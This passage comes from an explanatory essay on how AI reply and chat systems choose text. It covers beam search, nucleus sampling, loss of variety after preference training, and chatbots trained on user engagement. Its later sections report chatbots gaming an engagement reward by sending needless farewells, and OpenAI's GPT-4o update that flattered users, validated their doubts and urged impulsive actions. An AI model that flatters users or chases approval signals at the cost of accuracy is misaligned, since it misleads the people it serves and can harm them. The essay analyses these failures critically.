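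The values of k and p<sub>0</sub> are invented. The 12% is Google's 2017 figure for replies sent from the Inbox app on phones. Hohenstein and colleagues treat it as a share of all Gmail messages and cite an estimate of 6.7 billion AI-written emails a day, which is far too high if the 12% covers only one app. The value of s for all email was probably lower than 12%, which would weaken the loop.

Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop. Hohenstein and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether language will become more uniform. In *Who Wrote this?* (2022), Wenker argues that people may gradually adopt suggested wording, and concludes from an experiment and interviews that suggestions and time pressure can reduce people's control over what they write.

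Evidence is mixed on whether suggested replies change what people type themselves. The Stanford Social Media Lab describes an experiment by Hannah Mieczkowski in which 35 pairs of strangers used a Google messaging app, and one person in each pair told the other how to arrange ten complex shapes. The suggestions were more positive than people's own language, but this did not carry over into the messages they composed, according to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024). In Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment, people typed slightly more positive messages when their partner sent more suggested replies. Robertson and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote more positive restaurant reviews when the predictive text leaned positive.

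A company could weaken the loop by removing tapped replies from its training data, since it already logs the taps. Google may have done this in 2017 as part of an unexplained change to its data sampling. To measure the loop's effect, a company could withhold suggestions from a random group of users for a year or more, then train one model on that group's replies and another on everyone else's.

### From three words to a whole draft

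Robertson and colleagues note that the time spent reading suggestions sometimes cancels out the time saved on typing. The benefits are clearer for people who find writing hard. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* summarises research in which people who used language models to help them communicate reported less anxiety and better communication. LaMPost, a research tool, helps people with dyslexia rewrite parts of an email and choose a subject line. A full draft can help somebody who is struggling with a difficult email much more than a three-word suggestion can.

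On 10 November 2026, Google began extending "Help me write", which drafts a full email from a short instruction, to all adult users of Workspace, its service for companies and schools (Google, 2026). The feature is on by default, but users and administrators can switch it off. The instruction solves one problem with the 2015 prototype, which had to predict whether the user wanted to accept or refuse.

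Shay and colleagues tested an early version of this approach by asking a 2022 version of GPT-3 to answer the Enron emails without telling it what to say. Its opening sentences averaged 9.54 words, close to the human length, and its tone was less skewed towards the positive than Smart Reply's. Its replies were also closer in meaning to the real ones, with an average similarity of 0.309, compared with 0.252 for the best of Gmail's three suggestions. Both scores are low, since 1 indicates identical meaning. GPT-3 wrote its own replies, whereas Smart Reply chose from a vetted list, so GPT-3 could write something unsafe or untrue.

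Full drafts also change the user's job from writing to editing. Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Content-Driven Local Response* that the phone apps they examined, including Gmail and Outlook, covered the incoming email with a pop-up while the user requested and checked a draft. They built an alternative in which users tap a sentence in the email and answer it by typing or choosing a suggestion. Users can then have AI turn these answers into a full reply. In a study with 126 people, this design still reduced typing and errors, and the replies varied more in content than those from full drafts.

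People may not use the extra control that a reply program gives them. In a preliminary trial, 17 people answered simulated emails on their own phones over five days. The program offered positive, negative and neutral suggestions for each sentence, and users could refine them by typing a few words. They accepted nearly 80% of their chosen suggestions without refining them, and for 30% of the emails they used only suggestions and made no edits afterwards.

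Other research suggests that drafts make people's writing more alike. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced essays that were more alike and less varied in words and ideas. For email, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports a shift in the styles that distinguish writers from different cultures. Writing could become more alike even if no draft ever became training data, because many people use the same few models.

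It is hard to tell which measures companies now use to improve these tools. Google's 2016 and 2017 papers and Microsoft's 2021 paper reported click rates, but Google's November announcement does not mention how many drafts people send or how much they edit them. Accepting a draft is a weaker signal than tapping a short reply, because the user may then rewrite most of the draft. Asking users what they want is also unreliable, as the title of *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) indicates. A company could learn more by comparing each draft with the email the user sent.

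## 2019–2026: Why the most likely text is often a poor text

Smart Reply only had to rank a list of vetted phrases. A program that drafts a whole email writes it word by word and could produce an almost unlimited number of texts, so the rule for choosing among them matters much more. In 2015 Vinyals and Le blamed their chatbot's dull replies on the training objective, and Li and colleagues dismissed random sampling as adding noise to an inadequate objective. From 2019 onwards, experiments showed that networks trained to maximise likelihood could write well, as long as the program did not search for the most likely text. The problem then came back in chatbots trained on human ratings, because that training can itself make the most common answers more likely.

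### The empty translation

Searching for the most likely output ought to work best in translation, since a sentence has only a few good translations. Beam search can miss the most likely one, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds it. Every extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so an unfinished translation can only become less likely. Their program could therefore abandon any unfinished translation that was already less likely than the best complete one so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences, with a network that translated into German:

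| Search | BLEU | Most likely translation missed | Empty translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most likely translation contained no words. Suppose, for example, that the network gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, and gives each word of a good translation a probability of 0.6. A good ten-word translation then has a probability of about 60 in 10,000, much higher than that of the empty one. A good 20-word translation has a probability of only about 0.4 in 10,000, so the empty one is more likely. Stahlberg and Byrne found that empty translations became more common as sentences got longer, and that the most likely translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

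Banning very short translations did not help much, because the search then picked translations only slightly longer than the minimum. But when Stahlberg and Byrne forced the exact search to produce translations of the same length as beam search's, the two had the same BLEU score. In translation, then, the most likely text is poor mainly because it is too short. Beam search works because it usually misses that text. A wider beam misses it less often, and the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows BLEU peaking at a beam width of 10 and then falling as the translations get too short.

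Stahlberg and Byrne called the empty translations a serious error in the network. Yoshida and colleagues' argument about rare bad examples offers another explanation. If one training pair in 10,000 has a blank translation, the network is correct to give a blank a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the mistake is to search for the most likely output. Both explanations may be partly right. The strongest network that Stahlberg and Byrne tested still gave the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, about half the rate of their main network.

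### A hundred heads in a row

A biased coin shows why the most likely sequence can be so unrepresentative. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times, with a 60% chance of heads on each toss. The most likely sequence is 100 heads. Changing one tail to a head multiplies a sequence's probability by 1.5, so 100 heads is 1.5<sup>40</sup>, or about 11 million, times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails.

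Nobody will ever see it, though, since its probability is about 7 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. About 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. A typical sequence has roughly the expected share of heads, so the single most likely sequence is not typical.

In the train example, "I love you" is like the sequence of 100 heads, and the 85 replies about the train are like the sequences with about 60 heads. The effect is stronger in longer texts.

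### Loops and nonsense

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared selection rules using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI network with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each rule. They then measured each set's perplexity under the same network, and counted the passages that ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times:

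| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all words | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest words | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Sampling from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search produced text that was far too predictable by the network's own probabilities. It continued a story about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes by naming a Mexican university and then repeating the name over and over. Such loops persist because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the network gives to the next one. With a beam of 64 or more, the program added nothing to the story, much like the empty translations.

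Holtzman and colleagues suggested that human text is never the most predictable text because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger networks with the same training objective would solve the problem. People probably do avoid the obvious, but typical text could be far less likely than the most likely text even if they didn't. For example, if a coin is biased towards heads, a typical sequence of 100 tosses is far less likely than 100 heads.

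Sampling from all words had the opposite fault. In the unicorn story, it produced a talking herd of “Bolivian Cavalleros” and a professor called Chuperas Omwell. Tens of thousands of unsuitable words each have a tiny probability, but if together they have 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-word text has about a 98% chance of containing at least one. A single unsuitable word can disrupt everything after it.

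As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each word only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose that after “See you at” the network gives “eight” 50%, “seven” 20%, “home” 15% and “nine” 10%, and spreads the other 5% over the rest of the vocabulary. With p = 0.9, the program keeps those four words and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so “eight” rises to about 53%. Always keeping the 40 most likely words would let in 36 bad ones here, and would exclude hundreds of good ones after “My favourite song is”.

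In a combined test of quality and variety, where 1 is the best possible score, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and sampling from all words scored 0.67. Sampling from the 640 most likely words scored 0.94, so a fixed cut-off also works if it keeps enough words. The small lead of nucleus sampling means little, because the researchers had to mix some unrestricted sampling into both methods to make the test work. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical justification by proving that a cut-off on probability can guarantee that every remaining word really could come next.

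Another common control is the temperature, T. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours the most likely words, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

### Meena and the bot that said “ok”

Google's chatbot Meena applied these lessons to conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena as a network of 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. Le helped develop Meena, and its training objective was the one he and Vinyals had called wrong.

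Crowdworkers evaluated it by judging whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers added the second question to catch generic replies, and built a trivial program called GenericBot to show why it mattered. GenericBot answers every question with “I don't know” and every statement with “ok”. The crowdworkers judged that 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT, but that none were specific, compared with 39% for DialoGPT. A chatbot trained only to make sense could therefore end up giving replies as generic as GenericBot's.

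Averaging the two percentages gives GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%. In free conversation, people scored 86% and the best version of Meena without extra filtering scored 72%. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in this score, so the versions that predicted human replies better also produced better ones. This surprised the researchers, given the poor record of automatic measures such as BLEU.

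Meena draws 20 complete replies at random, at a temperature of 0.88, and keeps the most likely one. This is still a search for a likely reply, but it covers only those 20. In 20 runs of 100 tosses with the biased coin, the most likely run would usually have about 69 heads, not 100. When the researchers asked "Why do you like the ocean?", sampling produced replies about snorkelling, the smell of the sea and growing up in a desert. Beam search with the same kind of network produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and many versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

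The 93% correlation applies to versions of one chatbot that all used the same selection rule, so it doesn't show that likely replies are good replies, and the ocean example suggests that they aren't. The training objective also doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Adiwardana and colleagues had removed any message that occurred more than 100 times in the data, much like the filtering that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had tried. Still, Meena showed that better prediction and a different selection rule could make replies much more specific without a new training objective.

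### Training on human ratings

Today's chatbots go through a further stage of training, and there the problem returns in a different form. Developers start with a model π<sub>0</sub> that has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of answers to the same message, and a reward model learns to give each answer y to a message x a score r(x, y) that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

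1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The scores can also come from users' reactions, as in the heart-reaction experiment in the next section.

The developers then train a new model π to get high scores. If they did only this, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from π<sub>0</sub>. For each message, training maximises

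Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because r equals β log e<sup>r/β</sup>, the two terms combine into

−β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) e<sup>r/β</sup> ) )

The products π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) e<sup>r/β</sup> don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a set of probabilities π*, and the objective becomes

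β log Z − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) )

Z doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are the same. The best possible model is therefore

π*(y|x) = π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> / Z

If two answers have the same score, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in π<sub>0</sub>. So this training doesn't have to reduce the variety among equally good answers if the reward model scores them equally.

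But suppose that raters like familiar text. The score is then the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being likely under π<sub>0</sub>:

r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α log π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)

Putting this into the formula multiplies each probability by an extra π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)<sup>α/β</sup>, so π* is now proportional to

π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)<sup>1 + α/β</sup> e<sup>r<sub>true</sub>/β</sup>

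If α equals β, the power is 2. An answer that was three times as likely as another equally good one becomes nine times as likely. If those are the only two answers, its share rises from 75% to 90%. Weakening the drift penalty makes β smaller and the power higher.

The train example shows what this does to a stock phrase. Suppose that raters think all the replies equally good, and ignore replies with a probability below 1%:

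| Reply | Original model | Power 2 | Power 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 replies about the train, together | 94.4% | 86.7% | 23.6% |
| “I love you” | 3.3% | 9.2% | 67.5% |
| “Thanks” | 2.2% | 4.1% | 8.9% |

At power 5, a random draw gives “I love you” two times out of three. Sampling no longer protects the user, because training has already concentrated most of the probability on the reply that beam search used to pick. In practice, raters would probably give “I love you” a low score as an answer to a flatmate, and the term for true quality would then make it less likely, but nothing would do the same to a bland but acceptable answer.

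### Do raters favour familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed this explanation and tested whether α is above zero, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities, with a margin of 0.07. This preference may be partly reasonable, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable. The estimate also uses the average probability per token, so we can't put it directly into the formula to calculate the power.

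The researchers also followed one open model, Tulu 3, through its training. They had it continue poems and measured variety as one minus the average similarity between its continuations. The score was 45.4% for the original model, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. Around 70% of the loss came before the preference training, so raters' taste for the familiar can't explain that part. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a conflicting study by Liu, which found that training on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it.

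Other researchers have found further causes. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, show that marking where the user's turn ends and the chatbot's begins narrows the range of answers, even at a high temperature. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to cause the loss of variety, whatever the raters like. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, so that an outcome gains no advantage merely from coming up often.

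Reward models can also score equally good answers differently. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, 25 for each item. Reward models agreed with people noticeably less when people thought the answers were about equally good. The formula for π* magnifies such errors. With β = 0.1, a meaningless score difference of 0.2 multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by e<sup>2</sup>, or about seven.

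### Asking for several answers

The simplest fix, called verbalized sampling, requires no training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model asked for one joke about coffee gives its most likely joke, but gives a range of jokes when asked for five with their probabilities. By their automatic measure, this method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. When asked for stories in the ordinary way, one model began three in a row with the disappearance of a woman named Elara. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a set.

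People also noticed the difference. Thirty judges for each task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. In up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Most of that gap seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since the plain request covered only 76.3% when it was put there too.

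The method works because a trained chatbot can often describe a range of answers that it can't produce when asked for one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), chatbots had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some questions, the most likely option's lead was more than 14 units on the logarithmic scale, or over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave the lead at about 1,100 to one.

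Raising the temperature also makes poor answers more common. If training has squared the original probabilities, a temperature of 2 on whole answers restores the original ratios between equally good ones, but it also halves the exponent of the quality term in the formula.

### The river of time

If many companies train their models in similar ways, different chatbots may give the same answers. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended questions from real users. They collected 50 answers per question from each of 25 models and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

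When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river, and a smaller group of answers called it a weaver. With min-p, a sampling rule designed to increase variety, 61.2% of response pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated texts are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Using the original answers, they compared pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

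Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% in the original data, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Overall, the newer models were no more varied than the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

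Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that most submissions came from chatbots and gave up on the comparison.

They also showed that changing the request helps somewhat. When they asked for a metaphor in the voice of a poet who avoids clichés, or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

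### When less variety does no harm

Variety seems undesirable when a question has one right answer. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out that searching for the most probable output suits tasks with many constraints, such as translation and question answering. But sharpening the probabilities, which makes the most probable answer even more probable, helps only if that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and four wrong ones 10% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% raises the right answer to 90%. If a popular misconception has 60% and the truth 40%, the same calculation lowers the truth to 31%.

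A loss of variety is not always evidence of damage. Liu's study found that after training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA got answers that all meant the same thing. For a factual question, that may be what the user wants, provided the answer is true.

Many requests have more than one good answer. When Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort real queries to chatbots, it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having one valid answer. The open-ended queries, about three quarters of the total, include requests to explain a concept, where most users would be happy with one good explanation, so the share that needs variety is probably smaller. Email is an awkward case because “Can you come on Friday?” has one right answer for each user, but the program doesn't know which.

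*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives a similar example. A program had to learn how different people like things explained. After reinforcement learning, it asked all eight users in the example the same three questions in the same order, although their preferences had little in common. Developers can easily miss such failures because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, the usual tests score one output at a time and each output looks fine.

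Variety can help on hard problems even when there is only one right answer. A program that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but still only a 10% chance if all 20 follow the same path. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes this point about mathematical proofs, and *PRISM* (2026) adds that a model stops improving in reinforcement learning when its attempts become too alike, because the rewards no longer give it anything new to learn from.

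Zhang and colleagues also had chatbots write 1,000 competition maths problems and trained smaller models on them. Models trained on problems from the ordinary request averaged 30.6% on three maths tests, below the 32.8% they scored with no extra training. Models trained on the most varied set of problems averaged 37.5%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, verbalized sampling made the answers more varied, and almost all of them were still correct.

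### Putting variety back into training

The formula for π* suggests correcting the reward directly by estimating α and subtracting α log π<sub>0</sub>(y|x). This would resemble the penalty Li and colleagues used in 2015, and overestimating α could likewise reward bad grammar.

Most published fixes instead change which answers the model learns from. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours answers that are good and rare; Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to the same request; and a method that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes a model trained to associate special markers with different kinds of answer, so developers can request another kind by changing the marker.

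*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that training on examples can move models with too much or too little variety towards the right level. It also warns that collecting more ratings won't stop a reward model from favouring conventional answers if the raters favour them, since a model that predicts the raters perfectly will reproduce their preference.

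## 2023–2026: Chatbots trained on users' hearts and thumbs-up

Paid raters are slow and expensive, and they may not want the same things as the people who use a chatbot. Some companies have therefore trained their chatbots on what users do, such as whether they keep chatting, tap a heart or press thumbs-up. In Google's 2017 system, clicks set only one number, but in these chatbots an engagement metric is the training signal, so it determines which answers the chatbot learns to give.

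### Keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built reward models from its users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a given reply. At each turn the chatbot sampled four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

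In one test this lengthened the average conversation by about 50%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. The company then compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
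| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the version that did the least of the three to bring people back. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the metric that businesses usually care about. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first and third rows is probably real.

None of these figures measures whether the conversations helped anyone. The app asked for star ratings, but 84% of the rated messages got the maximum four stars, so the ratings provided little information. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Conversation length also depends on more than the content of the replies, since it fell by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay.

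Choosing among four replies limits how far the chatbot's behaviour can shift. A reply it writes once in 100 attempts appears in a set of four about 4% of the time, so the app can't show it more often than that. Repeated training doesn't have this limit, because each round starts from the chatbot the previous round produced.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply and add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. They first checked which first-day reactions predicted whether a new user would still be active in days 8 to 14. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

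The comparison adjusted for how many messages and images each person had requested on the first day, but it still shows only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot are more likely both to tap hearts and to come back. Ten points is also a very large difference, because users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, and the best version in the experiment raised that rate to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase of 0.028 points would improve their odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

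The reward model learned from one million replies, each labelled by whether it had received a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled replies that had them to make up 10% of the examples. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. The replies it scored highest were often warm, empathetic farewells. The model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Han and colleagues relied on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, to compensate.

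They also tested whether the heart model could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, they averaged the model's scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of a conventional 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.80.

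### What the heart-trained chatbots did

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Each then answered at least a million messages from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with “bye” |
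| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A million replies receive about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so the increases are roughly 97 and 280 hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034).

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% for the middle version and 16% for the most heavily trained one, but these percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. The formula that turns scores into raters' choices gives a better idea of the loss. If every answer's score had dropped by the average amount, a rater would prefer the baseline's answer to the middle version's about 52% of the time, and to the most heavily trained version's about 56% of the time.

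The most heavily trained version had a stock phrase, "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye at every turn. It did this most often when a message was unclear, which is also when the 2015 prototype suggested "I love you". But the prototype's phrase came from its selection rule, whereas the chatbot said "bye" because the reward model scored it highly.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Chai's first reward model would have given such a reply a low score, since a goodbye tends to end the conversation. So two engagement metrics can push a chatbot in opposite directions.

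### How many hearts came from saying goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing “bye” were about twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. That is enough to estimate how much the farewells contributed. Call the average heart rate h. The share of replies with “bye” rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or 2.08 points, and each of the extra ones should earn about 2h instead of h. The gain is

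0.0208 × (2h − h) = 0.0208h

or about 2% of the average rate. So the extra farewells explain only about 2 of the 28 points. For the middle version, they explain 1.3 of the 9.7. To account for the whole 28%, a message with “bye” would have to earn more than 14 times the average number of hearts.

This sum is based on a correlation. People often tap a heart as they finish a conversation that went well, so the heart may be for the conversation and not the farewell. A “bye” in reply to a greeting may not attract any extra hearts, in which case the true contribution is below 2 points. But counting only “bye” misses other farewells, such as “take care” or “have a wonderful day”, so closing remarks as a whole could have contributed more.

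Most of the increase probably came from elsewhere, and Han and colleagues suggest a warmer tone as the cause. Software rated the heart-trained chatbots' replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks, while the length of the replies hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone probably matters most. But this evidence is also correlational, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Meta could test it by rewriting the baseline's replies in a warmer tone, without changing their content, and checking whether they receive more hearts.

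### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

The correlation of 0.95 is compatible with the goodbyes because it tested only whether the reward model's score predicted hearts, not whether hearts identified replies that serve the user. The score does seem to have predicted hearts. The two heart-trained chatbots' average scores were 18% and 33% above the baseline's, and their live gains were 9.7% and 28%, with margins of roughly 9 points either way, so the predictions were about right. Hearts were less reliable as a measure of what users needed.

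A correlation across existing models also can't reveal a problem with behaviour that hardly varied among them. In an invented example, a reply's score is q + f, where q is how well it serves the user and f is how much it sounds like a farewell. Among the ten older models, q varies five times as much as f, and the two are unrelated. The score's correlation with q is then 0.98, so it seems an excellent measure of quality.

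Now train a model to raise the score, with a penalty for changing its behaviour. Training maximises

q + f − (aq² + bf²)/2

where q and f are now the changes from the starting model, and a and b are the costs of making them. The best choice is q = 1/a and f = 1/b. Adding farewells is much easier than giving better answers, so suppose that b is a tenth of a. Then f rises ten times as much as q, and 91% of the gain in the score comes from farewells. This is one form of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target.

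In this example quality still improves a little, but in Meta's experiment the helpfulness score fell, partly because the objectives compete. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, the three weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness has 54% of the total instead of 70%.

Han and colleagues found that trying several weights and choosing a moderate one limited the damage. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. A farewell would then earn the reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting. This seems better than a fixed weight, because no number of hearts could make up for an unhelpful answer. It would help less with a warm but inaccurate answer if the helpfulness model also missed the inaccuracy.

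### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

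The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, “which had been holding sycophancy in check”. This is the same kind of dilution as in Meta's weights, although OpenAI published no numbers. The update also changed how the company used fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The thumbs ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

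OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model “felt” slightly off. Google had acted on its employees' feedback about “I love you”, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions. Those reactions measured approval, so they could hardly reveal that the chatbot had been trained too heavily to win it.

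OpenAI now calls the release “the wrong call”. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the results from users look good. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A thread on the company's forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes another passage, where OpenAI says it “focused too much on short-term feedback”.

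Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this focus is hard to avoid with current methods. Regret or progress towards a goal may show only weeks after a conversation, when it is hard to tell which reply caused it. A thumbs-up arrives at once and applies to a single reply. Han and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than hearts.

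Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule its objections. The researchers suggest measuring the results partly with established psychological questionnaires. But questionnaire scores are proxies too, and a chatbot trained to raise them might learn to influence the answers without improving users' lives. They would still be slower and more informative proxies than a thumbs-up.

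### Learning whom to flatter

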